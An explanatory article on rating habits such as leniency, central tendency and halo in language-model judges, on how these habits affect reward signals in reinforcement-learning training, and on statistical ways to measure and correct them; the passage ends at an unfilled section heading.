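# Response-style biases in language model raters and their effect on trained behavior

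## What is a response style, and how does a language model become a rater?

A response style is a rater's habit of using a scale in a particular way, whatever they are rating. Suppose two people grade the same answer to a tax law question on a scale from 1 to 5. They have the same opinion of it, that it is sound but a little thin on the exceptions. One gives it a 3 because they use 3 for competent work, while the other gives it a 4 because a 3 feels like a complaint.

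Psychologists and survey researchers have documented response styles in people for about a century. These habits now matter for artificial intelligence because language models grade the outputs of other models, and developers use the grades as rewards in training. The grading model is the *judge*, and the model that trains on its grades is the *policy*. A judge that gives 4s where another would give 3s may or may not change what the policy learns, depending on the response style and on how the training procedure turns grades into rewards.

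Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas (2013), in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, define a response style as a tendency to answer survey questions "in certain ways regardless of the content". Response styles shift averages and can also create correlations between largely unrelated things. In data they take from Baumgartner and Steenkamp, health concern and ethnocentrism had a correlation of 0.28, which fell to 0.02 once the researchers controlled for response styles. Presumably, people who tend to pick high numbers had done so on both sets of questions. Studies in the same review found that response styles were stable over one year, and that the habit of agreeing was stable over four.

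Part of the problem is that a number on a scale has no agreed meaning by itself. The survey methodologist Jon Krosnick therefore recommended labeling every point on a scale with words to clarify what it means.

### The habits and their names

In attitude surveys, people answer questions about themselves. A language model judge is more like a supervisor appraising somebody else's work, and personnel psychologists have their own terms for the errors in such appraisals. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles and found that researchers used the same terms for different things, so the definitions need some care.

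*Leniency* is rating higher than the quality of the work warrants, and *severity* is rating lower. Some of the articles that Saal and colleagues reviewed instead called a rater lenient whenever the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. That definition is easier to apply, but it assumes that average work belongs at the midpoint, and employers spend money on recruitment and training so that their employees' average work will be better than that. Similarly, when a language model judge rates a policy that writes well, a mean of 4 out of 5 may be right. The first definition is better, but using it requires knowing what rating the work warranted.

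*Central tendency* is the crowding of ratings around the middle of the scale. Saal and colleagues distinguish it from *restriction of range*, which is crowding around any point. A judge that gives nearly everything an 8 out of 10 restricts the range without showing central tendency. Its ratings are about as useless for telling two responses apart as ratings that are nearly all 5s.

*What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* (2025), a study of job applicants' questionnaires, defines *extreme responding* as a preference for the highest and lowest points on a scale, and *acquiescence* as a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. An acquiescent judge will lean toward yes both when asked whether a response cites its sources and when asked whether the response fails to cite them.

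*Halo* occurs when a rater's overall impression influences its score on every criterion. The rater gives the tax answer a 5 for style because it reads smoothly, then a 5 for accuracy without checking it. Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920. Nisbett and Wilson, as cited by Saal and colleagues, later distinguished a weak version, in which the impression fills in where the evidence is ambiguous, from a strong version, in which it overrides evidence that was sufficient for an independent assessment. Only an experiment can demonstrate the strong version. Unlike the other habits, halo can appear only when there are at least two criteria.

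The choice of statistic can decide what a researcher finds. In a study that Saal and colleagues summarize, police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form. One form produced less halo when the researchers measured the correlations between criteria, but the other produced less when they measured the spread of each officer's ratings across criteria. The conclusion about leniency also reversed, depending on whether they used average ratings or the skew of the distribution.

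### Scale habits and content preferences

Everything so far concerns how a rater uses the scale. Much of the research on language model judges concerns what they reward: longer answers, answers in a certain tone, text that the judge itself wrote. These are content preferences. A small formula keeps the two apart:

$$s = f(q + b)$$

Here *s* is the score and *q* is the quality of the response. *b* is what the judge adds or subtracts for features that shouldn't count, and *f* is how the judge turns the resulting opinion into a number. Content preferences are part of *b*, and response styles are part of *f*. The two tax-law raters have the same *q* + *b* but a different *f*.

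In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) catalog what can go into *b*. They tested seven language model judges and eight "typed decision models", which are newer, cheaper systems that return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Most of the tests change one thing that should not matter, such as adding a fake citation to the worse of two answers. The researchers then count how often the verdict changes, beyond how often it changes when the same judge gets the same prompt twice. Other tests pad an answer, claim that most people prefer it, or attribute it to a famous model. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language model judges were less biased than the typed decision models, and they hardly changed their verdicts when the two answers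 swapped places.

In all of these tests, the judge picks the better of two answers and never gives a score. It could therefore pass every test and still give every response an 8 when asked for scores.

It can be hard to tell *f* from *b*, partly because an outsider sees only *s*. Suppose a judge gives long answers high scores. It may prefer length, or the long answers may really be better. The judge may also be lenient toward anything it has trouble checking, which includes long answers. Such leniency is a habit in using the scale, but it depends on content, so it doesn't belong cleanly to either *f* or *b*. Halo is also a mixture, because a liking for polished prose is a content preference, while letting it affect the accuracy score is a rating habit. A judge that favors whichever answer comes first is hard to classify too. It ignores content altogether, much like a rater with a response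 style, but it uses no numerical scale.

### Where judges come into training

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it write responses, attaching a reward to each, and making the better-rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can often compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running tests. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, this approach fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can verify the answer. When the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K2 model in 2025, it noted that developers can verify competition code but usually not a research report.

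The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes this division in a large training run. Moonshot used rule-based rewards for tasks with verifiable solutions and "generative reward models", which are judges in the sense used here, for general-purpose tasks. These judges assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance to the context, appropriate level of detail, and the aesthetic quality of what the model builds. A program probably couldn't check whether a reply has the right level of detail. Moonshot also used judges in addition to the verified rewards in areas such as coding and search. The report describes the judges as fine-grained evaluators rather than pass-or-fail ones, so they have some kind of scale, which they can use well or badly.

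At Anthropic, the quality a model judges can be character. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behavior the company intends for its model Claude. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), lists "rankings of possible responses" among the training data that Claude uses the constitution to produce. Amanda Askell of Anthropic has described a similar procedure for character training, in remarks that appear in *Lecture 13* of the RLHF Book's course on training models from feedback. The model writes queries relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by that trait. Rankings contain no scores that could cluster, so they avoid some of the habits above, but the rater's content preferences remain.

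### Three formats for a grade

In *pointwise scoring*, the judge reads one response and gives it a number, say from 1 to 10. The number can serve as the reward with little or no change, and every habit listed above can affect it.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then has to convert that choice into a reward, for example by comparing each response with several others and calculating the share of comparisons it wins. Some pairwise prompts also ask for numerical ratings. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (2026), the judge compares two answers and then rates each from 0 to 10, with equal ratings counting as a tie. A judge that uses only two or three of those eleven numbers will probably declare more ties than it should.

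A *checklist rubric* breaks the judgment into separate criteria, each of which the response meets or does not meet. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which applies the method to essay scoring, defines the reward as

$$r = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

Here *r* is the reward and *k* is the number of criteria. Criterion *j* has weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is therefore the weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total weight. Suppose the tax answer has to state the correct rule (weight 3), name the exceptions (weight 2) and use plain language (weight 1). An answer that states the correct rule in plain language but omits the exceptions gets a reward of 4/6, or about 0.67.

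With a checklist, the judge no longer has to choose between a 3 and a 4, but it still has to decide what counts as naming the exceptions, and an acquiescent judge will pass answers that don't name them. Many systems also allow an answer between yes and no. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge may answer yes, part or no, which amounts to a three-point rating scale whose midpoint lets the judge avoid a definite answer. Checklists make it possible to score a wider range of tasks, but they also bring what *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls "a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier", and the verifier here is the judge.

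### From a grade to a change in the policy

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training loop of modest size. The team, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on questions that another model generated from scientific and technical documents. At each step, the policy (the model being trained) receives 64 questions and writes 32 responses to each, which together form that question's *response group*. A separate judge model, whose weights stay fixed, reads each response alongside a passage from the source document that the policy never sees, and awards points on five to ten weighted criteria. A program adds up the points and divides by the maximum to give a reward between 0 and 1.

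That makes 2,048 gradings per step, far more than human raters could supply. After training, the policy earned 71.7% of the available reward on new questions. This figure is also a rubric grade, so it cannot alone show that the answers improved in ways the rubric misses. The policy's gains on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to the training documents are more independent evidence of improvement.

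The policy does not learn from the raw reward. Bhattarai and colleagues used GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that compares each response with the rest of its group. *KV-Skill* (2026) gives the standard form of the comparison:

$$\widehat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

*R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of response *i*, *R̄* is the average reward of all *G* responses in the group, and *σ* is the standard deviation of those rewards. Dividing by the group's standard deviation puts advantages on a similar scale whether the group's rewards are close together or spread out. The tiny constant *ε* prevents a division by zero when all the rewards are equal. *Â<sub>i</sub>* is the *group-relative advantage*. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the Los Alamos system, every token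 (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so a good paragraph and a bad one in the same answer both become more likely or both become less likely.

If four responses score 3, 4, 4 and 5, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are roughly −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The stricter of the two tax-law raters might have given them 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the advantages would be the same. However, few rating habits shift every score by the same amount.

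Developers vary this calculation. Bhattarai and colleagues compare each response's score with the average score of the other responses in its group, which multiplies the numerator by *G*/(*G* − 1), an increase of about 3% in groups of 32. The change in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* matters more for response styles because Moonshot subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. A judge that spreads its scores widely therefore has a larger effect on the policy than one that ranks the responses identically but keeps its scores close together.

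## How can a rater's style be separated from the quality of what it rates?

A rater that averages 8 out of 10 may be lenient or may have graded good work, and its scores alone can't show which. The usual solution is to have several raters score the same responses. If one rater averages 8 and another averages 6 on the same hundred responses, the gap must come from the raters. Determining which is more accurate also requires a reference, such as human scores or responses of known quality.

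Having several judges rate the same responses can change a conclusion about bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges at first seemed to favor their own selections, and Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap between its scores for its own selections and its scores for other models' selections. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The signs of self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good selections from bad ones.

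### What a correlation leaves out

Researchers usually validate a judge by correlating its scores with human scores. A correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it stays the same if the judge takes three points off everything. An *intraclass correlation* (ICC) for absolute agreement does register the missing points:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

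The first variance comes from differences between responses that the raters agree on, and the second from differences between the raters' averages. The third covers everything else, mainly disagreement about particular responses. Here is an invented example with five answers on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Rater | Scores for the five answers | Mean | Correlation with the human | ICC with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
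| Human | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6.0 | | |
| Judge A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Judge B | 5, 4, 7, 8, 8 | 6.4 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Judge A has a perfect correlation, but its ICC is only 2.5/7, because the variances are 2.5 for answers, 4.5 for raters and 0 for residual error. With a pass mark of 6, judge A would fail all three answers that the human passed, while judge B would make no mistakes. Judge A is better for ranking the answers. The consistency version of the ICC leaves out the rater term and would give judge A a perfect 1.00, so a researcher who reports an ICC needs to say which version it is.

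### The many-facet Rasch model

An ICC shows that raters disagree, but it gives no estimate of how severe each one is. For that, exam researchers often use the *many-facet Rasch model*, which the psychometrician John Linacre set out in 1989. It describes the choice between two neighboring points on the scale, such as a 3 and a 4:

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = q - \alpha - \delta - \tau_k$$

*P<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of score *k*, and *P<sub>k−1</sub>* the probability of the score just below it. The left side is the log-odds of the higher score. On the right, *q* is the quality of the response, *α* the severity of the rater, *δ* the difficulty of the criterion, and *τ<sub>k</sub>* the threshold for that step of the scale. A response is more likely to get the higher score if it is better, and less likely if the rater is severe, the criterion is hard to satisfy, or the threshold is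 high.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, and the criterion difficulty and the threshold are both 0. For a judge with a severity of −1, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1 − (−1) = 2. The odds are then *e*², or about 7.4 to 1, so if the score is a 3 or a 4, the chance of a 4 is 88%. For a judge with a severity of +1 rating the same answer, the log-odds are 0 and the chance is 50%.

Software estimates all these values together by finding the ones that best fit the whole table of scores. A judge that scores everything low gets a higher severity estimate, and an answer that all the judges score low gets a lower quality estimate. The judges don't all have to score every answer, because two judges with no answers in common can still be compared through a third that shares some answers with each. The zero point has to be set from outside the data, because adding 1 to every quality and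 every severity would leave the log-odds unchanged. The scores therefore can't show whether the whole panel is severe.

The model also makes strong assumptions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) points out that the model treats all raters as equally consistent. It also gives each rater one severity for all responses. The standard version uses the same thresholds for every rater, so it has no term for a judge that gives mostly middle scores. Because *q* is only what the raters have in common, the model will count length as quality if every judge on a panel favors long answers.

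### Judges that are severe on one task and lenient on another

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed his hypotheses and analyses in advance, then fitted the model to the scores of 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. All 12 graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, and 11 also graded 1,400 English school essays. Each judge scored each essay it graded three times.

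On ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, all but one of the judges scored below the human reference on average. The average differences ranged from 189 points below for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 30 points above for Llama 3.3 70B, yet the judges' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Sunkavalli's variance estimates imply that the intraclass correlation (ICC) between single scores from two judges is about 0.60 for absolute agreement and 0.72 when differences in average severity are excluded.

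The human reference for ENEM came from websites that correct students' practice essays, and those graders may have been generous. This could move the zero point but wouldn't change the gaps between judges. Two trained raters scored each English essay, and all 11 judges were also severe on all four sets of those essays. The judges' average scores were 12% to 31% of the score range below those of the trained raters, who differed from each other by about 1%.

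*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found the opposite for hate speech. The study used an existing collection of social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten items, from disrespect to calls for genocide. It fixed the comments' hatefulness and the items' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 70 heavily rated comments. All nine were less severe than the median human, which on this scale means they rated the same comments as more hateful. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily (a correlation of 0.52).

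The same model can be severe on one task and lenient on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most severe of Sunkavalli's judges on the English essays, scoring 31% of the range below the trained raters. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had the same model grade short science answers against checklists of ten elements, and it was lenient by about half an element per answer. It accepted 10.4% of the missing elements and rejected only 0.1% of those present. The tasks differ in too many ways to say why, but a judge's severity in one study may not apply to a developer's own task. Even with the same essays, Sunkavalli found that switching from five separate criteria to one overall score changed severity by −0.79 to +0.41 human standard deviations, depending on the judge.

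Severity also changes when the provider updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average score shifted in all five. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered ENEM scores by 133 points, while going from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. The smallest shift was 19 points, between two versions of Claude Opus. He used the models through one hosting platform, so some of the change could come from how the platform runs them.

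Differences of this size can also affect research outside grading. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three models apply the same rubric to the same work tasks to measure how exposed occupations are to AI. The highest average score among the models was 3.6 times the lowest. A US county-level estimate was significantly negative with one model's ratings but positive and insignificant with another's.

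### What is left after removing severity

A judge can have the right average and still be wrong about individual responses. In Sunkavalli's audit, a single score was reliable for nine of the 12 judges, meaning the same judge would give nearly the same score again. The other three needed an average of two scores. But on three of the four English sets, even the best judge was further from a trained rater's scores than the second trained rater was. Averaging more scores from the same judge would make the result more consistent but not more accurate.

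Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found something similar with 17 open-weight judges of at most 14 billion parameters. The judges rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to these ratings and another to the ratings of eight people. The judges' ratings separated the summaries more reliably than the human ratings (0.95 against 0.86). But the two models' quality estimates, which were already adjusted for rater severity, correlated at only 0.37. Using only the larger judges and the three human experts raised the rank correlation to 0.69, so the smaller judges and the non-expert raters probably account for much of the disagreement.

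The same study looked for ratings far from the fitted model's predictions, a sign that a case is hard to judge. People and language models had trouble with different cases, with a correlation of only 0.145 between their difficulties. Language models had more trouble than people with consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source, and less trouble with coherence.

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remains between a judge's scores on different criteria after the statistical model accounts for quality, severity and difficulty. His planned analysis compared judges on the Brazilian essays with trained people on the English ones. Halo averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the people, a gap slightly larger than the 0.10 threshold he had set in advance. When he later had judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the people, the judges showed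 less halo. Their median was 0.19 on one set, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, against 0.53 and 0.59. He considers the question unresolved because he ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo of six cheaper judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16.

### Subtracting severity from scores

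The simplest correction is to measure the judge's average difference from a trusted rater on responses both have scored, then subtract that difference from all the judge's later scores. If the judge scores 189 points too low on average, each later score is raised by 189. This doesn't change group-relative advantages, because subtracting the group mean already removes any constant offset, but it matters for pass marks and wherever scores from different judges or versions are used together.

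Sunkavalli tested the correction on held-out essays. The judges' root-mean-square error was 191 points without the correction, and it fell to 167 with ten human-scored essays, 162 with 30, and 160 with 100. These figures are about what one would expect if roughly 160 points of disagreement about individual essays remain after severity is removed. An offset estimated from *n* essays would then have an error of about 160/√*n*, which is 51 points for ten essays and 16 for 100. Using more human-scored essays reduces only the error in the offset, not the disagreement about individual essays.

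At a pass mark of 600, the correction reduced the share of all essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. After the correction, Nova Lite wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

The number of shared responses needed depends on the size of the difference. Sunkavalli could usually detect four of the five version changes by scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of a judge, but the 19-point change took about 100. His whole audit cost around $460 in fees, so most developers could afford to run such a check regularly.

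When there are no trusted scores, answers known to be right or wrong can mark the ends of the scale, but only if the judge can tell them apart. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges that weren't shown the correct answer scored correct answers 3.91 out of 5 on average and wrong ones 2.32, a gap of less than half the scale's range.

A single offset doesn't work when a rater's severity varies. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this gap arises because some essays are in the bottom fifth only because a human scored them too low, and any second rater will seem generous to those. For the English essays, he avoided this problem by sorting them by one trained rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. The pattern held in two of the four sets, disappeared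 in the third and reversed in the fourth. Where it holds, adding the same number of points to every score makes the overrating of weak essays worse.

Severity can also vary with the criterion or the subject. Sachdeva and Boudol tested 90 combinations of model and item, and in 30 of them the model's severity differed significantly from its overall level. The models applied the general label of hate speech more readily than expected and the items on dehumanization, violence and genocide less readily. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected from their overall severity. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly more severe. The Rasch model can include a term for each such combination, and Mignemi and colleagues even estimate a rater's severity toward each individual subject, but estimating each extra term requires shared ratings.

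A rater's severity is hardest to correct for when it differs between the things being compared. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the new version of a system has a true pass rate of 65%, 2 percentage points higher than the old version's. The judge is 3 points less likely to recognize good outputs from the new version, perhaps because they look unfamiliar, so the measured change is −0.25 points. Subtracting the same offset from both versions' scores would not change this difference, and the new version would still appear worse.

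### Reliability depends on the sample

Some researchers have tried to assess judges with reliability statistics that need no human scores at all. Zhu's checklist study shows the difficulty. One popular statistic, KR-20, measures whether the items on a test rank people consistently, and applied to a checklist it measures whether the criteria rank responses consistently. For *K* criteria with an average correlation of *ρ* between them, a standardized form is

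$$\frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

The formula for KR-20 has no term for the judge. With ten criteria and an average correlation of 0.098, it gives 0.52. Zhu built the science answers himself, so he knew which elements each one contained and could compare the judge's verdicts with the true ones. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, which were wrong 4.72% of the time, and 0.5231 for the true verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore also score about 0.52, so the figure can't be read as the judge's reliability.

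KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, depends mostly on how much the responses differ in quality. In a simulation with a constant error rate, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the set of answers more varied. Errors can also raise it if a judge that wrongly accepts one element of an answer tends to accept others in the same answer. Zhu recommends reporting KR-20 for the judge's verdicts next to its value for the true verdicts, along with the judge's rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection.

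The ICC has the same weakness. Judge B in the table above had a response variance of 2.5 and a remaining variance of 0.4. If it graded a more uniform set of answers, with a response variance of 0.4, its ICC would fall from 0.86 to 0.50 with no change in its accuracy. The answers in a response group all come from one policy, so they probably differ less than those in a typical benchmark. A judge's reliability on the benchmark may therefore poorly predict how well it separates the responses within a group.

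### False signs of bias at the ends of a scale

Many audits change one feature of a response and measure how much the score changes. To find out whether a judge treats two groups differently, the auditor compares the score changes for the two groups, a method called *difference-in-differences*. The limits of the scale can distort this comparison. Suppose that adding citations raises a judge's underlying rating of any answer by one point, but the scores it gives must fall between 1 and 5. Answers from one model go from 3 to 4. Answers from a better model start at 4.8 and can only reach 5. The first gain is 1 point and the second is 0.2, so the judge seems to reward citations less in the better model's answers, although its underlying rating of both rose equally.

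A judge can also limit the differences a benchmark can measure by rarely using part of the scale. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far models encourage users' one-sided emotional attachment to them, compares two judges whose rankings of the tested models correlated at 0.98. The first judge gave an average score of 0.60. The second averaged 1.26, largely because it rarely gave a 0, even to control responses that the first judge scored as keeping proper boundaries. This raised the control scores and shrank the difference between treatment and control. Of 160 such contrasts, 128 were significant with the first judge and 78 with the second. For the Claude models, which had the lowest control scores, the estimated effects turned negative with the second judge.

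One check is to repeat the analysis without the scores near the limit of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports an audit in which judges gave lower scores after seeing an earlier score, and the drop was larger for scores that had started near the top. Away from the top, 50 of 60 shifts were still downward, with an average of −0.23 points, so the scale's upper limit couldn't explain the whole effect.

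Another option is a *Tobit model*, which treats a 5 out of 5 as "5 or more" and estimates the underlying opinion. *The As-If Machine* (2026) applies one to a survey experiment with people. For one question, the share of participants at the top of the scale rose from 3.8% to 10.7%, and the correction increased the estimated effect only from 0.49 to 0.53 standard deviations. The correction would matter more for a judge that gives the top score to half of what it reads, but the estimate would also depend more on assumptions about opinions the scale didn't record.

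## Do language model judges crowd the middle of the scale and avoid its low end?

Supervisors who rate employees from 1 to 5 mostly give 3s and 4s and rarely give a 1 or a 2. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, show this pattern in data from several firms, then use three experiments to test whether GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rates people the same way. The first task had no objective standard, while in the last a statistician could work out the best possible rating.

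### Three experiments with GPT-5-mini

In the first experiment, the model rated the 2024 performance of each S&P 500 chief executive. The prompt gave only the names of the executive and the company, so the model had to rely on what it learned in training. The labels were typical of company appraisals, with 5 for "Outstanding / Exceptional", 3 for "Meets Expectations" and 1 for "Unsatisfactory". About 60% of the executives got a 3, and almost none got a 1.

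Those ratings might be fair, since most people who run large companies may meet expectations. Rilke and Sliwka therefore tried labels that specify what share of executives belongs in each category. A 5 now meant the best 20% of S&P 500 chief executives, a 4 the next 20%, and so on down to a 1 for the worst 20%. The model put 0.2%, or one person, in the lowest category and 3.4% in the category above. The average would have been 3 with a fifth of the executives in each category, but it was 3.57, higher than the 3.41 with the ordinary labels.

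Some crowding around 3 would make sense here, because a rater who knows little about an executive risks the smallest error by guessing the middle category. Such guesses would still average 3, though, so ignorance can explain the shortage of 1s but not the high average.

People usually spread their ratings out more when they rate several colleagues together. Model ratings also spread out more when the prompt listed three or five executives at once, but mostly upward. In groups of five with the 20% labels, the share of executives rated in the lowest category reached only 0.8%, or four executives. The average rating rose by another 0.11 points with those labels and by 0.21 with the ordinary ones.

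The second experiment used job applications, whose quality the researchers could control. GPT-5-mini wrote 540 applications for three entry-level jobs, such as junior business analyst. Each was written to a randomly chosen quality level, from the bottom fifth to the top fifth. One bottom-fifth application mentions using Excel "a bit" in group projects, while a top-fifth one describes automated reports and forecasts that became up to 15% more accurate. A separate copy of the model then rated each application without access to the intended level.

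This time the ratings crowded the upper part of the scale. With the ordinary labels, applications from the lowest level mostly got a 2 or a 3, and those from the next level mostly got a 3 or a 4. Rating applications in groups of five lowered the average by 0.27 points with the ordinary labels and 0.49 with the 20% labels, but it had raised the average for the executives. With groups of five and the 20% labels, the model put about a fifth of the applications in each category, as instructed.

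Individual ratings improved less than the overall distribution did. When the model rated applications one at a time with the ordinary labels, its ratings differed from the intended level by an average of 0.75 points. Rating them in groups of five reduced this error by 0.24 points, but the 20% labels barely changed it. The intended level is also an imperfect standard, because GPT-5-mini may have trouble writing a really bad application. If so, some of those 2s and 3s were correct.

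The third experiment reused data from an earlier study by David Kusterer and Sliwka, in which online workers typed out text from hard-to-read images. Each worker completed ten pages of ten images. The rater saw the result for one randomly chosen page and knew that the average worker got 42.5% of all images right. Time limits differed between pages, so one page was only a rough guide to a worker's overall performance.

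With the ordinary labels, the model gave 56.5% of the workers the middle rating, though it was much less lenient than before. With the 20% labels, the crowding in the middle and the leniency both disappeared, even though the model rated one worker at a time. Rilke and Sliwka think having the distribution of results helped.

They then asked for a rating from 0 to 100 that reflected the worker's results on all ten pages, as the human supervisors had given in the original study. The model's ratings almost exactly followed a straight line:

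$$\text{rating} = 20.2 + 0.525 \times \text{percentage correct on the page}$$

The model rated a worker who got 30% on the page at about 36, and one who got 90% at about 67. Both ratings are closer to the average of 42.5 than the page results are, which is the correct Bayesian adjustment when evidence is weak. A 30% result, for instance, may reflect a short time limit on that page. A worker with 42.5% would get 42.5, so the model doesn't inflate ratings overall. The human supervisors used the page results in a similar way on average, but they differed widely from one another, and the model's average error was 8.9 points smaller than theirs.

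The last result complicates the idea of central tendency, because moving scores toward the middle is correct when the evidence is weak. It is a bias only when a rater does it more than the evidence warrants. To show that bias, a researcher needs work whose quality is known fairly well, including plenty at both ends of the scale.

### Clock drawings

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), Zhang, Elluri and colleagues at the University of Florida had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 score drawings from the Clock Drawing Test, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. In this test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a human rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The team used 597 drawings from a national study of older Americans, with about 100 at each score, and gave the models each drawing with a description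 of the six scores.

GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 0.67 points and 92% of its scores within a point of the human score. It did much worse at the ends of the scale, giving a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have had a 0 and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that should have had a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only three of those 100. The newer GPT-5.4 had a larger average error than GPT-5, 0.75 points, and gave 3 or less to more than half of the drawings that should have had a 4 or a 5. GPT-5 made the same kinds of error on 386 drawings from Thailand.

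Any error on a 0 or a 5 has to be toward the middle, because those are the ends of the scale. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image classifier they trained on thousands of scored drawings. GPT-5's score was too close to the middle for 34.0% of the drawings, against 25.6% for the classifier. So GPT-5 has a central tendency on this task, but it is smaller than it appears from the figures for the 0s and 5s.

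The two ends of the scale also seem to involve different problems. GPT-5 gave the lowest score, 0, to 35% of the drawings that deserved it and to only 2% of those that deserved a 1. It could tell the two groups apart to some extent but used the lowest score too rarely, which is a response style. It gave the highest score, 5, to 22 of the drawings that deserved it and to 26 that deserved a 4. GPT-5 apparently couldn't tell which drawings were best, because a rater that was merely reluctant to give extreme scores would still give its few 5s mainly to those drawings. Zhang and colleagues instead interpret the scores of 5 as more evidence of that reluctance.

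The effects of changing the prompt fit this reading. When the team added 30 scored drawings as examples, five for each score, GPT-5's average error fell to 0.56, and the share of 5s it scored correctly rose from 22% to 52%. The share of 0s it scored correctly rose only from 35% to 41%. The examples probably showed the model what a 5 looks like but did less to reduce its tendency to avoid 0s.

Another version tested whether medical language was making the model's ratings cautious. The researchers removed all mention of neuropsychology and told the model it was an expert in image quality. The average error rose to 0.82 and the share of correct 5s fell to 5%, so the medical language doesn't seem to be the cause.

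### Newer models and written work

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found the same compression in marks for essays and exam answers. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models gave the weakest assignments too many marks and the strongest too few. The researchers had tried 27 prompts with each model and kept the most accurate one for each. All of the chosen prompts listed how common each grade was, and the one for GPT-5.4 also warned against bunching marks in the middle. Averaging the three models' marks did not remove the compression either, because all three made the same error.

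Errors in the human marks may explain part of that compression, as in Sunkavalli's comparison of weak and strong essays. Each assignment had only one mark, and past studies of psychology degrees in Britain found correlations between markers as low as 0.47.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) had two of the newest models tested so far, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Sonnet, rate the novelty of research ideas. The models gave a 3 in 48 of their 60 ratings of ideas that human reviewers had graded 1 or 2 out of 5. To check whether the models were unaware of the earlier work that made an idea unoriginal, the researchers took 20 submissions that reviewers had rated low in novelty and showed the models a closely related paper that each submission had failed to cite. Only three of the 40 ratings changed, all from 3 to 2. In a larger test with 277 ideas, none of the six current systems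 gave a 5.

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

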